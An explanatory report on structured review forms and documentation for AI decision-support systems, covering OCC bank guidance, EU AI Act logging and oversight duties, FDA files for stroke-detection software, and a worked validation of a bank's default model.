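# Structured review forms for AI decision support in medicine, law and finance

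## What a structured review form records and when it is required

A structured review form is a set of fixed questions that a named person answers after checking an AI system or its output. The answers stay on file, so a manager, a regulator or an opposing lawyer can later see what the reviewer looked at and concluded. Organisations have most reason to use one with a decision-support system, which is software that informs decisions for which a person remains responsible. A doctor may rely on such software when choosing a drug, a lawyer when deciding which documents to hand over in a lawsuit, and a bank officer when deciding on a loan.

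Medicine, litigation and banking had records like these well before generative AI. The law requires some of them, while people complete others out of professional habit or because their hospital's software is set to require them.

### Attestations and records

An attestation is a signed statement that a review took place, without the review's findings. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published something close to one in November 2026 in *Super Intelligence*, its framework for examiners who look at how banks use AI. The title uses the current US administration's term for artificial intelligence. In a footnote, the OCC disclosed that it had prepared the framework with the help of AI and that the content "has been reviewed, edited, and approved by a human."

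A reader can learn from the footnote that somebody checked, but not who, when or what they checked, so it is weak even as an attestation. Senior Deputy Comptroller James M. Gallagher signed the bulletin that accompanied the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), but signing a bulletin is not the same as reporting a review of it.

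A structured record of the same review would contain much more information. In the preceding footnote, the OCC cites a definition in the United States Code and an executive order at a particular page of the Federal Register. The reviewer could record on a form whether they opened both sources, whether each one supported the sentence, and what they changed as a result. The form would also include the reviewer's name, the version of the draft, the AI system that helped to write it, and the parts that nobody checked. The list of unchecked parts is often the most useful to an outsider. The OCC may keep a record like this internally, but the public has no way to tell.

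Attestations are useful because they take seconds to sign, and the signer accepts responsibility and may face consequences if the attestation proves false. Filling in a record takes longer, and a careless reviewer can still do it without looking.

### Three uses of a form

People use review forms for three different jobs, and a form designed for one of them serves the others badly.

A system review checks whether a system is fit for a stated use, either before it is used or after it changes. For example, before buying software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, a hospital might ask which patients the developer tested it on and whether they resemble the hospital's own.

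An output review is a check of one recommendation, classification or text produced by the system. For example, a doctor who receives a sepsis warning examines the patient and either acts on the warning or overrides it. An override is a person's decision to depart from the system's recommendation.

The remaining job is checking the reviewers. A second person repeats a sample of finished reviews, ideally without seeing the first reviewer's answers (blind review). If the two disagree, they need a stated procedure for settling it (adjudication).

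Success at one of these jobs does not guarantee success at the next. Software that passed its system review can still give a bad recommendation a month later, and a thousand completed output reviews are of little use to the hospital if its doctors clicked through them. A form designed for a system review, on which a team can spend weeks, would also take too long for a doctor who has perhaps a few seconds to answer a warning.

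### Measuring a review

Checking the reviewers requires some terms, which an invented example can introduce. Suppose software sorts 100 documents for a lawsuit. Twenty are responsive, meaning they fall within what the other side has asked for.

| | Really responsive | Not responsive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marked it responsive | 16 | 9 | 25 |
| Software discarded it | 4 | 71 | 75 |
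| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of all relevant items that the review found, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Precision is the share of items marked relevant that are relevant, here 16 of 25, or 64%. The elusion rate is the share of discarded items that are relevant, here 4 of 75, or about 5%. The elusion rate looks reassuringly low even though the software missed a fifth of the relevant items, because most discarded items are irrelevant.

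Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The software in the example misclassified 13 of the 100 documents. A lawyer might classify 10 of those 13 correctly without seeing the software's answers, but correct only 4 when the answers are on the screen. The six-document difference is the effect of automation bias. A high rate of agreement with the software does not reveal this effect, because someone who approved all 100 answers unread would still be right 87 times.

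### Four older practices

A medical device manufacturer keeps a file on each device's intended use, design, risks and tests, and inspectors can ask to see it. The trade association MedTech Europe says in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation* that, in the European Union, a company developing AI software to detect cancer in pathology samples must already demonstrate clinical validity and manage safety throughout the product's life.

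Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician a recommendation or a warning about a patient, such as a warning that two drugs interact. A clinician who overrides a warning often has to choose a reason from a fixed list, called a reason code, before the software will continue.

In e-discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side searches its electronic files for what the other requested, reviewers mark each document as responsive or not. They also list the documents they withhold, such as confidential legal advice, in a privilege log that the other side can read and contest.

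Banks use statistical models to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. People who did not build the model test it and record their findings in a validation report. The aim is effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the independence, skill and authority to force changes.

Device files and validation reports are thus mostly records of system reviews, while reason codes and document coding record output reviews.

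### Whether the records are mandatory

It is common to hear that such records are "mandated". For some of them that is right.

| Record | What binds the person who keeps it | If nobody keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical device file | Statute and regulation | The regulator can act against the manufacturer |
| Reason for overriding a clinical warning | Professional custom and hospital policy | A matter for the employer, unless other law applies |
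| Relevance coding in a lawsuit | Agreement between the parties, or a court order | The court can enforce its order |
| Privilege log | Court rules, with details often fixed by agreement or order | The party may lose the right to withhold the documents |
| Validation report on a conventional bank model | Supervisory guidance | No supervisory criticism for departing from the guidance |
| Review of a bank's generative AI | No specific rule; examiners have a framework | No enforceable standard to breach |
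| Logs and oversight of high-risk AI in the EU | Regulation, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Fines, once the duties apply |

Device files have the firmest legal footing, but much medical software falls outside the device rules. In 2016, Congress removed some decision-support software from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets this exclusion, and *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), from the law firm Covington, lists the criteria. Software that meets all of them needs no device file. One criterion is that the developer must intend the software to let a clinician independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the clinician does not rely primarily on it. This criterion concerns only what the clinician can see and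 does not require the clinician to write anything down. Reason codes generally come from hospital policy and from how a hospital sets up its software.

In American litigation, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires both an attestation and a record. A lawyer must sign each response to the other side's discovery requests, and the signature certifies that the lawyer made a reasonable inquiry. A party that withholds privileged documents must also describe them well enough for its opponent to assess the claim of privilege. The rule does not prescribe a form for relevance coding, so the parties agree on a procedure or a judge orders one, as a federal court in Chicago did in 2018 in the Broiler Chicken antitrust litigation.

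The word "mandated" fits bank model validation least well. On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced their 2011 model risk guidance. The OCC wrote in its covering bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), that the new text contains no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". It had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year. Many older accounts cite the 2011 guidance by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. A contributor to American Banker notes in *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* that its successor is SR 26-2. A bank that still cites SR 11-7 as its reason for validating a model is therefore relying on a withdrawn document.

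The agencies also left generative AI and agentic AI (systems that can take actions on their own) out of the April guidance. The OCC's November framework is aimed mainly at those systems, but it sets no enforceable standards either, and Newsroom America reported that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The law firm Morrison Foerster tells clients in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the framework still offers insight into what examiners may consider, and that using AI does not change a bank's underlying legal obligations. A bank may sensibly keep records in case an examiner asks for them, but it would be wrong to describe this precaution as a legal requirement.

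### Logging and human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closest to a general legal mandate, and its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* includes credit scoring and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery among its examples of these systems. The Act divides the duties between providers, who develop a system or put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work.

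*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems run. These logs can contribute to an audit trail, a time-stamped history of who entered or changed what in a record. They are not review forms, because a log can show that the system made a recommendation at 14:05 without showing why a doctor agreed with it.

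Article 14 of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text, mainly requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop it, and "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, treat this as an attempt to "de-bias" human oversight by law. An inspector would have trouble verifying awareness from records, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) makes the broader point that traditional compliance tests cannot easily address a requirement of effective oversight. Article 14 does not require overseers to record why they accept or override an output.

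*Article 26*, also in the European Commission's text, gives deployers their own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. A financial institution that follows the internal governance rules of EU financial law counts as having met the monitoring duty, and it keeps the logs with the documents it already holds under that law.

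The Act comes closest to requiring a record of an output review for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in camera footage. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, migration and border authorities. The log must record who checked the match, when the system was used, the database and the input that produced the match. It need not include what the checkers compared or how confident they were, so the legal minimum is still an attestation, though an unusually well-documented one.

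The Act does provide for forms with fixed questions, but they are for reviewing systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, requires the European Commission to create a simplified technical documentation form for smaller companies and requires assessment bodies to accept it. The Commission must also adopt a template for providers' plans for monitoring systems after sale by 2 September 2027. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for the Act, must develop a questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessments that certain deployers, including lenders that score credit, carry out before first using a system.

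As of December 2026, Articles 12, 14 and 26 do not yet apply. Before the amendment, the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* by the law firm Taylor Wessing. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring. Annex III also covers some AI in the administration of justice, but not a law firm's review of documents for a client. For AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, which include medical devices, the rules apply from 2 August 2028. The 2028 date could matter less for medical AI if a December 2025 Commission proposal, also described by Taylor Wessing, makes the device rules the primary framework.

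Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Companies that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025).

The rules apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design of those systems changes significantly afterwards. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change. A private clinic or a bank that installs a system in 2026 may therefore never have these duties for it, unless an update counts as a significant design change. Whether an update counts is likely to become a question early with generative AI, because developers often replace the underlying model.

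## Documenting a medical device before it is used

This section uses ContaCT, software from the US company Viz.ai, to explain the file that a manufacturer keeps on a medical device. ContaCT checks CT scans of the head for a blocked large artery and alerts a specialist when it detects a possible blockage. Such a blockage can cause a severe stroke, and doctors have little time to treat it. The FDA authorised ContaCT in February 2018. Viz.ai later renamed it Viz LVO, after the medical term "large vessel occlusion".

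Viz.ai's full file is confidential, but the FDA has published detailed advice on what a file for an AI device should contain. The advice is in the draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (FDA, 2025), which was issued in January 2025 and was still not final in October 2026. The FDA had put the final version on its second-tier "B-list" for fiscal 2026. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the agency made it a top priority for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of advice on generative AI. The final version will still only make recommendations, although parts of it describe duties that regulations already impose.

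### Intended use and hazards

A file begins with the intended use, which covers who will use the software, on which patients and for what decision. ContaCT is a "notification-only, parallel workflow tool", according to the FDA record republished by Innolitics, a consultancy. The software alerts a specialist while a radiologist reads the scan as usual. According to Innolitics' record for Viz LVO, nobody should rely on that software to make or confirm a diagnosis.

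This wording limits what the manufacturer has to prove. To claim that its software can rule out a stroke, Viz.ai would need evidence that patients without an alert could safely wait. The FDA also wants the file to list compatible scanners, the training users need, and any settings they can change. A hospital that raises the alert threshold will get fewer false alarms but miss more strokes, so it matters who is allowed to change it.

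The hazard analysis lists what could go wrong, both in normal use and when something breaks. Manufacturers usually follow an international standard, ISO 14971. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, reduce the risks they judge unacceptable, and check that the reduction worked. Part of an analysis for stroke software might look like this invented example:

| What could go wrong | Possible harm | Control | Evidence for the control |
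|---|---|---|---|
| The scan comes from an unsupported scanner | The software misses a blockage | The software rejects the scan and tells the user | Tests with unsupported scans |
| The alert goes to a specialist who is off duty | Treatment starts late | The alert passes to a colleague after a set time | Trial runs with hospital staff |
| A radiologist sees no alert and leaves the scan until later | Treatment starts late | Training, and a screen that never shows "no stroke" | Usability tests with radiologists |

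The last row describes automation bias, which is the hardest risk to control because the software may be working as designed. In its draft, the FDA asks manufacturers to include such risks, which arise when users misunderstand or lack information.

### Design reviews and signatures

The manufacturer holds design review meetings at planned stages of development to check the work so far. According to FDA training slides, adequate design controls might have prevented 44% of voluntary device recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. In 1990, Congress authorised the FDA to require such controls, and the requirement took effect in 1997.

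The Quality Management System Regulation came into force on 2 February 2026. It replaced most of the FDA's own text with references to ISO 13485, an international standard for device manufacturers. According to FDA's *Medical Devices Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024), the aim was to bring US requirements into line with those of other regulators.

Under the old rule, every design review had to include someone who was not directly responsible for the stage under review. The new regulation does not explicitly require this, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *US device makers get 2 years to comply with FDA quality management*. The standard instead calls for representatives of the functions concerned and other specialists as needed. The National Law Review describes independent reviewers as "strongly encouraged". *FDA Town Hall* (2026), an attendee's notes on an FDA presentation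 in January 2026, records that the agency expects design review teams to make decisions independently. A manufacturer that lets only the developers review their own software may therefore break no explicit rule, but it should expect an inspector to ask about the practice.

The standard requires a design review record to identify the design, the participants and the date, and to include the results and any actions needed. This is considerably more than an attestation, but participants do not have to list what they did not examine.

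Internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews used to be exempt from routine FDA inspection. The new regulation removed that exemption, according to Partha Anbil's *Navigating The New Era Of Design Controls For SaMDs* in Med Device Online. Inspectors can now compare what managers knew with what the company did about it. The change might also make some auditors write more guardedly.

According to Anbil, the term "medical device file" has replaced older names such as "design history file". But ISO 13485 also has a separate "design and development file", which is the first place to look for design review records.

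No single rule names a signatory for every part of the file. The manufacturer's own procedures decide most of them, and the independence required varies a good deal:

| Part | Who completes or approves it | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and labelling | Staff whom the manufacturer designates | None specified |
| Hazard analysis | Competent staff, with a final review by someone with authority | None specified |
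| Design review record | Representatives of the functions concerned, and specialists | Encouraged, but no longer explicitly required |
| Correct answers for the test scans | Specialist doctors | They should not see the software's output |
| Usability test | Clinicians who resemble the intended users | Participants should not normally be the manufacturer's employees |
| Statement that a 510(k) submission is truthful and complete | A responsible person at the manufacturer | None |

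### Tests on scans and with clinicians

To measure the software's accuracy, a manufacturer needs scans for which it knows the correct answer. Innolitics' *Brainomix 360 Triage LVO* describes the test of a competing product, for which two US neuroradiologists supplied the answers, with a third presumably there to settle disagreements. The manufacturer tested the software on 308 scans from 14 US hospitals and clinics. To pass, the software had to score more than 80% on both sensitivity and specificity (the share of scans without a blockage that it correctly does not flag). It achieved 90% sensitivity and 92.9% specificity.

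In its draft, the FDA asks for three kinds of blinding where they apply. The doctors who set the correct answers should not see the software's output, the people who use the software in the study should not see the correct answers, and the developers should not see the test scans. Otherwise they could adjust the model until it did well on those particular scans. For the same reason, the file should identify the version tested and explain any difference from the version released.

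Even a properly blinded test can overstate how often a device's alerts will be correct in a hospital. Innolitics' *StrokeSENS LVO* describes a test of another stroke product on 217 scans with a blockage and 183 without. Sensitivity was 89.4% and specificity 87.4%, which means 23 missed blockages and 23 false alarms. Nearly nine in ten alerts were correct, but more than half of the test scans showed a blockage, which would be unusual in a hospital. If only one scan in ten did, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 89 correct alerts and 113 false ones per 1,000 scans, so only 44% of alerts would be correct.

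A quality check that rejects unclear scans can also make a model look more accurate than it is, since an unclear scan may just be a difficult one. If such a check had removed 15 of the 23 blockages that StrokeSENS missed, the model's sensitivity would have risen to 96% without any improvement in the model itself. The FDA recommends that manufacturers report how many cases the check rejects and recalculate the results, counting every rejected case as an error.

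The evidence for ContaCT included a comparison with two neuroradiologists, according to the FDA. Imaging Technology News (2018) reported that sensitivity and specificity were both 90%. In over 95% of cases, the software notified the specialist sooner than the usual process did, by an average of 52 minutes. These figures measure accuracy and speed, not how many more patients recovered.

None of these accuracy figures measures how doctors behave when they use the software. For products that help doctors interpret images, the FDA's draft describes reader studies, in which doctors read scans with and without the software. Unlike tests of the software alone, these studies can reveal automation bias.

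Usability testing addresses some of the same questions. The manufacturer identifies critical tasks, which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all, and then watches intended users attempt them. The FDA's general guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each group of users. A test of stroke software might include 15 neurologists who receive alerts and 15 radiologists who read the scans. Observers could send a neurologist an alert during a simulated shift and note whether the neurologist opens the full scan or decides from the preview on their phone.

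The manufacturer should then report what it learns in the labelling, which includes the instructions and much of the information given to users. The FDA wants the labelling to cover known limitations and test results for different groups of patients and scanners. For instance, if the study included few patients under 40, the labelling should warn that the software's accuracy for them is uncertain.

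### Submission and the FDA's questions

The route to market depends on the device's risk and on whether a similar device is already on sale. High-risk devices generally need premarket approval. Most others that need FDA review go through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to an existing one, known as the predicate. ContaCT had no predicate, so Viz.ai used the De Novo route for new devices of low to moderate risk. The FDA's decision created a new device class, so later stroke products could use the 510(k) route.

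Manufacturers must prepare 510(k) submissions in eSTAR, a free interactive PDF form, unless an exemption applies. The FDA's draft lists where each document belongs in the submission. For example, the hazard analysis goes under software documentation, and the clinical test results go under performance testing. eSTAR is a structured form for the whole device. It can show an applicant that a section is empty, but an FDA reviewer has to judge whether the hazard analysis is adequate.

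Reviewers can settle small points informally. For larger ones, the FDA sends a request for additional information, commonly called a deficiency letter, which puts the submission on hold. A 510(k) applicant has up to 180 days to answer. Under FDA policy, reviewers should, for each deficiency, acknowledge what the applicant provided, explain why it is not enough, and state what would resolve the problem and why the decision depends on it.

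A reviewer of stroke software might write that the study protocol does not explain whether the neuroradiologists could see the software's output. If they could, the reported sensitivity might be too high. The manufacturer could then supply its blinding procedure or have different doctors reread the scans. This format is useful beyond medicine because it stops a reviewer from asking for "more validation" without saying what is wrong. The FDA does not routinely publish these letters, so outsiders rarely see which parts of a file it questioned.

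The FDA usually publishes a summary after a positive decision. FDA staff write the summary for a De Novo device, while the manufacturer normally writes it for a 510(k) device. A 510(k) applicant may instead file a statement promising to provide safety and effectiveness information on request.

The FDA's draft includes a sample summary for an invented heart-screening program with a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 83%. The summary explains in plain language that, if 200 of 1,000 patients have the disease, the program will find 168 of them and wrongly flag 136 healthy people. Its results table gives the total number of patients as 2,500, although the columns add up to 25,000, an error that a required arithmetic check would have caught.

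### What the public summaries omit

Real summaries are often much less informative than the sample summary. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the summaries for 691 devices and found that 47% omitted the study design, 53% omitted the sample size and 82% omitted the number of sites. Only 31 summaries (4.5%) described the demographics of the people studied. Where a sample size was available, the median was 300, with a range of 5 to 374,160. All 691 devices predate the FDA's 2025 draft, so the study cannot show whether the draft has improved reporting.

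The problem also exists outside the United States. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* covered 20 products approved in Japan. None had published the age, sex and ethnicity or nationality of the patients in its standalone test, and 16 had published only the number of cases.

The confidential file holds more than the summary does, which limits what studies of the summaries can prove. A 510(k) summary only has to explain why the FDA found the device equivalent to its predicate, and the draft guidance tells manufacturers to leave out trade secrets. Researchers generally have no access to the rest. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, for instance, relied entirely on online sources and documents on the FDA's website. A missing sample size in a summary therefore doesn't prove that nobody tested the device or that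 the FDA never saw the figure.

The reply is less convincing as a defence of the omissions. A sample size is hardly a trade secret, and the public records of both Brainomix and StrokeSENS include one. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software cannot read the confidential file either, so it has to ask the manufacturer and may not know what to ask for.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* found registered trials for only 34 of those devices. Confidentiality does not explain the low number, because trial registers are public. Radiology, the category in which the FDA places ContaCT, had trials for 3 of its 1,059 devices. Manufacturers do not usually have to register retrospective tests on stored scans, such as the one for StrokeSENS, so many of the devices without a registered trial in patients may still have had some testing.

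### Changes approved in advance

A manufacturer that makes a significant change to an authorised device normally has to submit the device to the FDA again. Viz.ai did this for Viz LVO in September 2022 and received a decision in 22 days, according to 510k Database's *K223042 Viz LVO ContaCT*. It used a Special 510(k), a faster route for well-defined changes to a manufacturer's own device. A 22-day review is still a burden for a company that wants to retrain its model every few months.

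A predetermined change control plan avoids this by letting the FDA approve certain changes before the manufacturer makes them. Congress gave the agency explicit power to authorise such plans in December 2022. The FDA finalised its guidance for AI devices in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*) and issued the current version in August 2025. Healthcare Dive reports that the FDA has already authorised plans through the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes.

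According to the FDA, a plan has three parts. The first describes each change the manufacturer intends to make, such as retraining the model on new scans or accepting scans from another make of scanner. The second, a modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. The third, an impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks.

The protocol, which contains most of the detail, must cover how new data is collected, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and how the update reaches users. FDA Law Blog's *Small Change* (2025) warns that most manufacturers' existing test protocols may cover only the performance tests, so manufacturers will have to add the rest from other documents.

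The FDA authorises the plan together with the device. Manufacturers can discuss a plan with the agency beforehand, but the law firm Foley & Lardner notes in *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* that the FDA does not authorise it then. Once authorised, the plan counts as one of the device's technological characteristics, so a manufacturer must generally return to the FDA to lower a pass mark. King & Spalding explains that the public summary should describe the planned changes, the test methods and the pass marks. A hospital could then see what standard each update has to meet.

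Suppose that a plan for stroke software allows retraining, provided that the manufacturer tests each new version on 200 fresh scans with a blockage. The plan sets a floor of 80% for sensitivity. To allow for luck in the choice of scans, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval must reach the floor. The FDA's sample summary uses the same approach, with a floor of 75%. The table shows some possible results, with intervals calculated by a common method, the Wilson interval:

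| Version | Blockages found | Sensitivity | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 176 of 200 | 88% | 82.8% to 91.8% | Pass |
| B | 168 of 200 | 84% | 78.3% to 88.4% | Fail |
| C | 172 of 200 | 86% | 80.5% to 90.1% | Pass |

Version B fails even though it found 84% of the blockages, because a test on only 200 scans leaves too much doubt about its true sensitivity. With 800 scans, the same 84% would have given an interval from 81.3% to 86.4%, and the version would have passed. The plan has to fix the number of scans in advance because the manufacturer could otherwise keep adding scans until it got the result it wanted.

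Version C is the weakest version that can pass, and it could be worse than the one now in use. If the current version found 180 of the 200 blockages, Version C would miss eight more, and the manufacturer could still release it without asking the FDA. The plan could prevent this by also requiring that a new version's sensitivity be no more than, say, two percentage points below the current version's on the same scans. It also needs a minimum specificity, since a model that flagged every scan would have perfect sensitivity.

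The manufacturer cannot release Version B under the plan, but it can keep the current version and retrain again as the protocol allows. According to Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, a change needs a new submission if it cannot meet its pass marks or falls outside the plan. Small changes outside a plan can be an exception, because the FDA's ordinary rules require a new 510(k) only for significant changes. In those cases, the manufacturer records its reasoning in its own file.

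Changes under a plan must also stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer of the stroke software would need a new submission to market it for detecting bleeding in the brain or for ruling out a stroke, however well the retrained model performed.

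## Validating a bank's model and recording the findings

A bank that makes personal loans usually has a model that estimates how likely each applicant is to default, or stop repaying. The estimate helps the bank decide whom to accept and what interest to charge. The FDA checks many medical devices before use, but no regulator does the same for most of these models, so the bank's own staff have to check them. Much of validation consists of getting one group of employees to criticise another group's work, and then getting somebody to act on the criticism.

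### The parts of a validation report

US regulators have never prescribed a form, and banks design their own templates, but most of the reports cover similar topics. The table is based on an invented report on a model for personal loans, where default means falling 90 days behind within a year of taking out the loan.

| Part | What the validator records | Entry in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and limits | The decisions the model may inform, and those it may not | Personal loans up to $25,000; not mortgages or business loans |
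| Data | Where the data came from and whom they leave out | 60,000 loans from 2018 to 2022, none through comparison websites |
| Conceptual soundness | Whether the method and inputs make sense for the purpose | Reasonable, but the bank verifies income only for applicants in branches |
| Outcomes analysis | How the predictions compare with what happened | 155 defaults among 5,000 loans, against 100 predicted |
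| Monitoring plan | What the bank will measure, how often, and what triggers action | A quarterly check; investigate if defaults exceed the prediction by 25% |
| Findings | Each problem, with its severity, owner and deadline | One high, one low |
| Decision | Approval, approval with restrictions, or rejection | Approval, except for applicants from comparison websites |

The purpose comes first because a sound model can do harm when used for a purpose it wasn't built for. A model built on personal loans has no data on borrowers with 25-year mortgages, so its estimate for one could be badly wrong even if the code has no errors.

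Under data, the validator checks for missing values, changes in how the bank defined default, and differences between past borrowers and present applicants. The bank does not know whether the people it refused would have repaid, and this gap in the data is very hard to close.

To judge conceptual soundness, the validator reads the developers' reasons for choosing the method and each input, and may try to rebuild the model from its documentation. If a competent outsider cannot rebuild it, the documentation is incomplete. The validator can find problems this way before there are any results to test. In the example, a validator could have asked about unverified income on the day the bank began lending through websites.

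Outcomes analysis covers calibration and ranking, which people easily confuse. A model is well calibrated if loans default about as often as it predicts; for example, about 2% of the loans it gives a 2% chance of default should default. It ranks well if the borrowers it scores as riskier default more often. A model can rank borrowers perfectly while underestimating every borrower's risk, and that error is much easier to fix than bad ranking.

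### Testing the predictions

The model in the example predicted that 2.0% of the 5,000 loans would default, and 3.1% did. If each loan had a 2% chance of default, independently of the others, the number of defaults would vary around 100 with a standard deviation of √(5,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or about 9.9. The bank saw 55 more defaults than predicted, which is 5.6 standard deviations. Under those assumptions, an excess this large would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

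That calculation overstates the evidence against the model. Borrowers do not default independently, because a rise in unemployment hits many of them at once. Suppose the true default rate varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. Random variation in which borrowers default has a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54 points. The gap of 1.1 points is then about two standard deviations, and a bank should expect a year like that occasionally, even with a good model.

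The validator therefore has to find out whether the problem was the year or the model. One way is to split the loans into groups. The validator should choose the groups before looking at the results, since anyone who splits the data in enough ways will find a group that did badly by chance.

| Group | Loans | Defaults predicted | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing customers | 3,000 | 48 | 51 | 1.7% |
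| New customers in branches | 1,200 | 30 | 33 | 2.8% |
| New customers from comparison websites | 800 | 22 | 71 | 8.9% |
| Total | 5,000 | 100 | 155 | 3.1% |

Borrowers from comparison websites account for 49 of the 55 extra defaults. A weak economy would probably have raised defaults in the other groups too, but their defaults were almost exactly what the model predicted.

The validator then checks how well the model ranks applicants within the website group. The 400 applicants the model scored as riskier produced 37 of the 71 defaults and the 400 it scored as safer produced 34, so its ranking of these applicants is little better than chance.

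### The finding as written

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | The model underestimates defaults among applicants from comparison websites and barely ranks them |
| Evidence | 71 of 800 loans defaulted, against 22 predicted; the riskier-scored half produced 37 of the 71 |
| Likely cause | The development data contain no such loans, and the bank does not verify these applicants' income |
| Consequence | The bank loses about 1.3% of what it lends to this group |
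| Severity | High |
| Action | End automatic approval for this group; build and validate a separate model |
| Owner | Head of consumer lending for the restriction; head of modelling for the new model |
| Deadline | Five working days for the restriction; 30 September 2027 for the new model |
| Proof needed to close it | System records showing no automatic approvals; a passed test on loans that the developers did not use |

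A real form would give the owners' names as well as their job titles, so that a particular person is accountable for any missed deadline.

The report should include the arithmetic behind the consequence so that others can dispute it. This calculation assumes that the bank loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults and earns 4% of the amount lent before any defaults. At the predicted default rate of 2.75%, losses would be 1.65% of lending and the bank would make a profit. At 8.9%, losses are 5.3% and the bank loses money on the group as a whole.

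On this bank's scale, a high finding means staff must stop using the model for the affected loans until the owner fixes the problem. A medium finding allows continued use with an extra control, and a low one can wait for the next review. The low finding in the example is that nobody recorded who approved a 2023 change to the definition of income.

Model owners bargain over severity ratings because a high rating has consequences for them. A manager may accept every fact in a finding and still press for "medium". The form should keep the validator's first rating alongside the final one, with the name of whoever changed it and the reason. It should record deadline extensions the same way. Otherwise a finding can stay open for three years while its deadline is repeatedly moved to the next quarter.

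The wording of a finding matters as much as its rating. If a finding reads "Model performance should be enhanced," the owner doesn't know what to do and the validator has nothing to check later. The FDA's format for deficiency letters would avoid both problems.

### Restricting or rebuilding the model

It would be a mistake to correct the total by simply multiplying every prediction by 1.55. The predicted rate for the 4,200 other borrowers would rise from 1.9% to 2.9%, although only 2.0% of them defaulted, and the bank would overcharge or refuse good customers. The prediction for website applicants would rise to 4.3%, still less than half the true rate. Scaling would have worked if defaults had exceeded predictions by a similar proportion in all three groups and the model had still ranked borrowers correctly by risk.

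Rebuilding the model deals with the cause, but it takes months, during which the bank would go on making loans that lose money. The bank also has little data on defaults. A common rule of thumb is that a model needs at least ten defaults for each input, so 71 defaults would support about seven inputs.

A restriction works within days and costs the bank little, since these loans are unprofitable anyway. But if the bank stops lending to website applicants altogether, the developers will have no new data on them for the replacement model. A sensible compromise is to let loan officers approve a small number of these applicants each month after verifying their income. The bank in the example should restrict the model immediately and rebuild it for this group, while keeping the existing model for everyone else.

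The validator then has to state in the report what would end the restriction. The validator should set the test before seeing the new model's results, much as a manufacturer sets pass marks for pre-approved changes to a device.

### How a report shows effective challenge

The 2011 US guidance popularised the term "effective challenge" and tied it to incentives, competence and influence. Incentives are the easiest of the three to overlook. Validators need a reason to look for faults, so their pay and promotion should not depend on whether the model is launched.

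A report can document the validators' incentives and competence by listing their names, qualifications and reporting lines. Their influence is harder to document, and the best evidence of it is a record of each question they raised, the developers' answer, and what changed as a result.

In the example, the developers might first answer that the economy was weak that year. The validator replies with the results for the other 4,200 borrowers. The developers next suggest that one careless website caused the problem, but the validator finds similar default rates for all four websites that send applicants. The developers then accept the finding. A reader who sees this exchange can judge whether the validator pushed hard enough, which is impossible if the report records only that "management agreed with the finding".

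The report should also include challenges that found no problem. For example, a validator might suspect that one input is out of date, test the model without it, and find no difference. Recording that test saves the next validator from repeating it and suggests that the validator looked for problems. If a bank's validators have changed nothing in 40 reports, its developers may be excellent, but an examiner would have reason to question whether the validators are seriously challenging the models.

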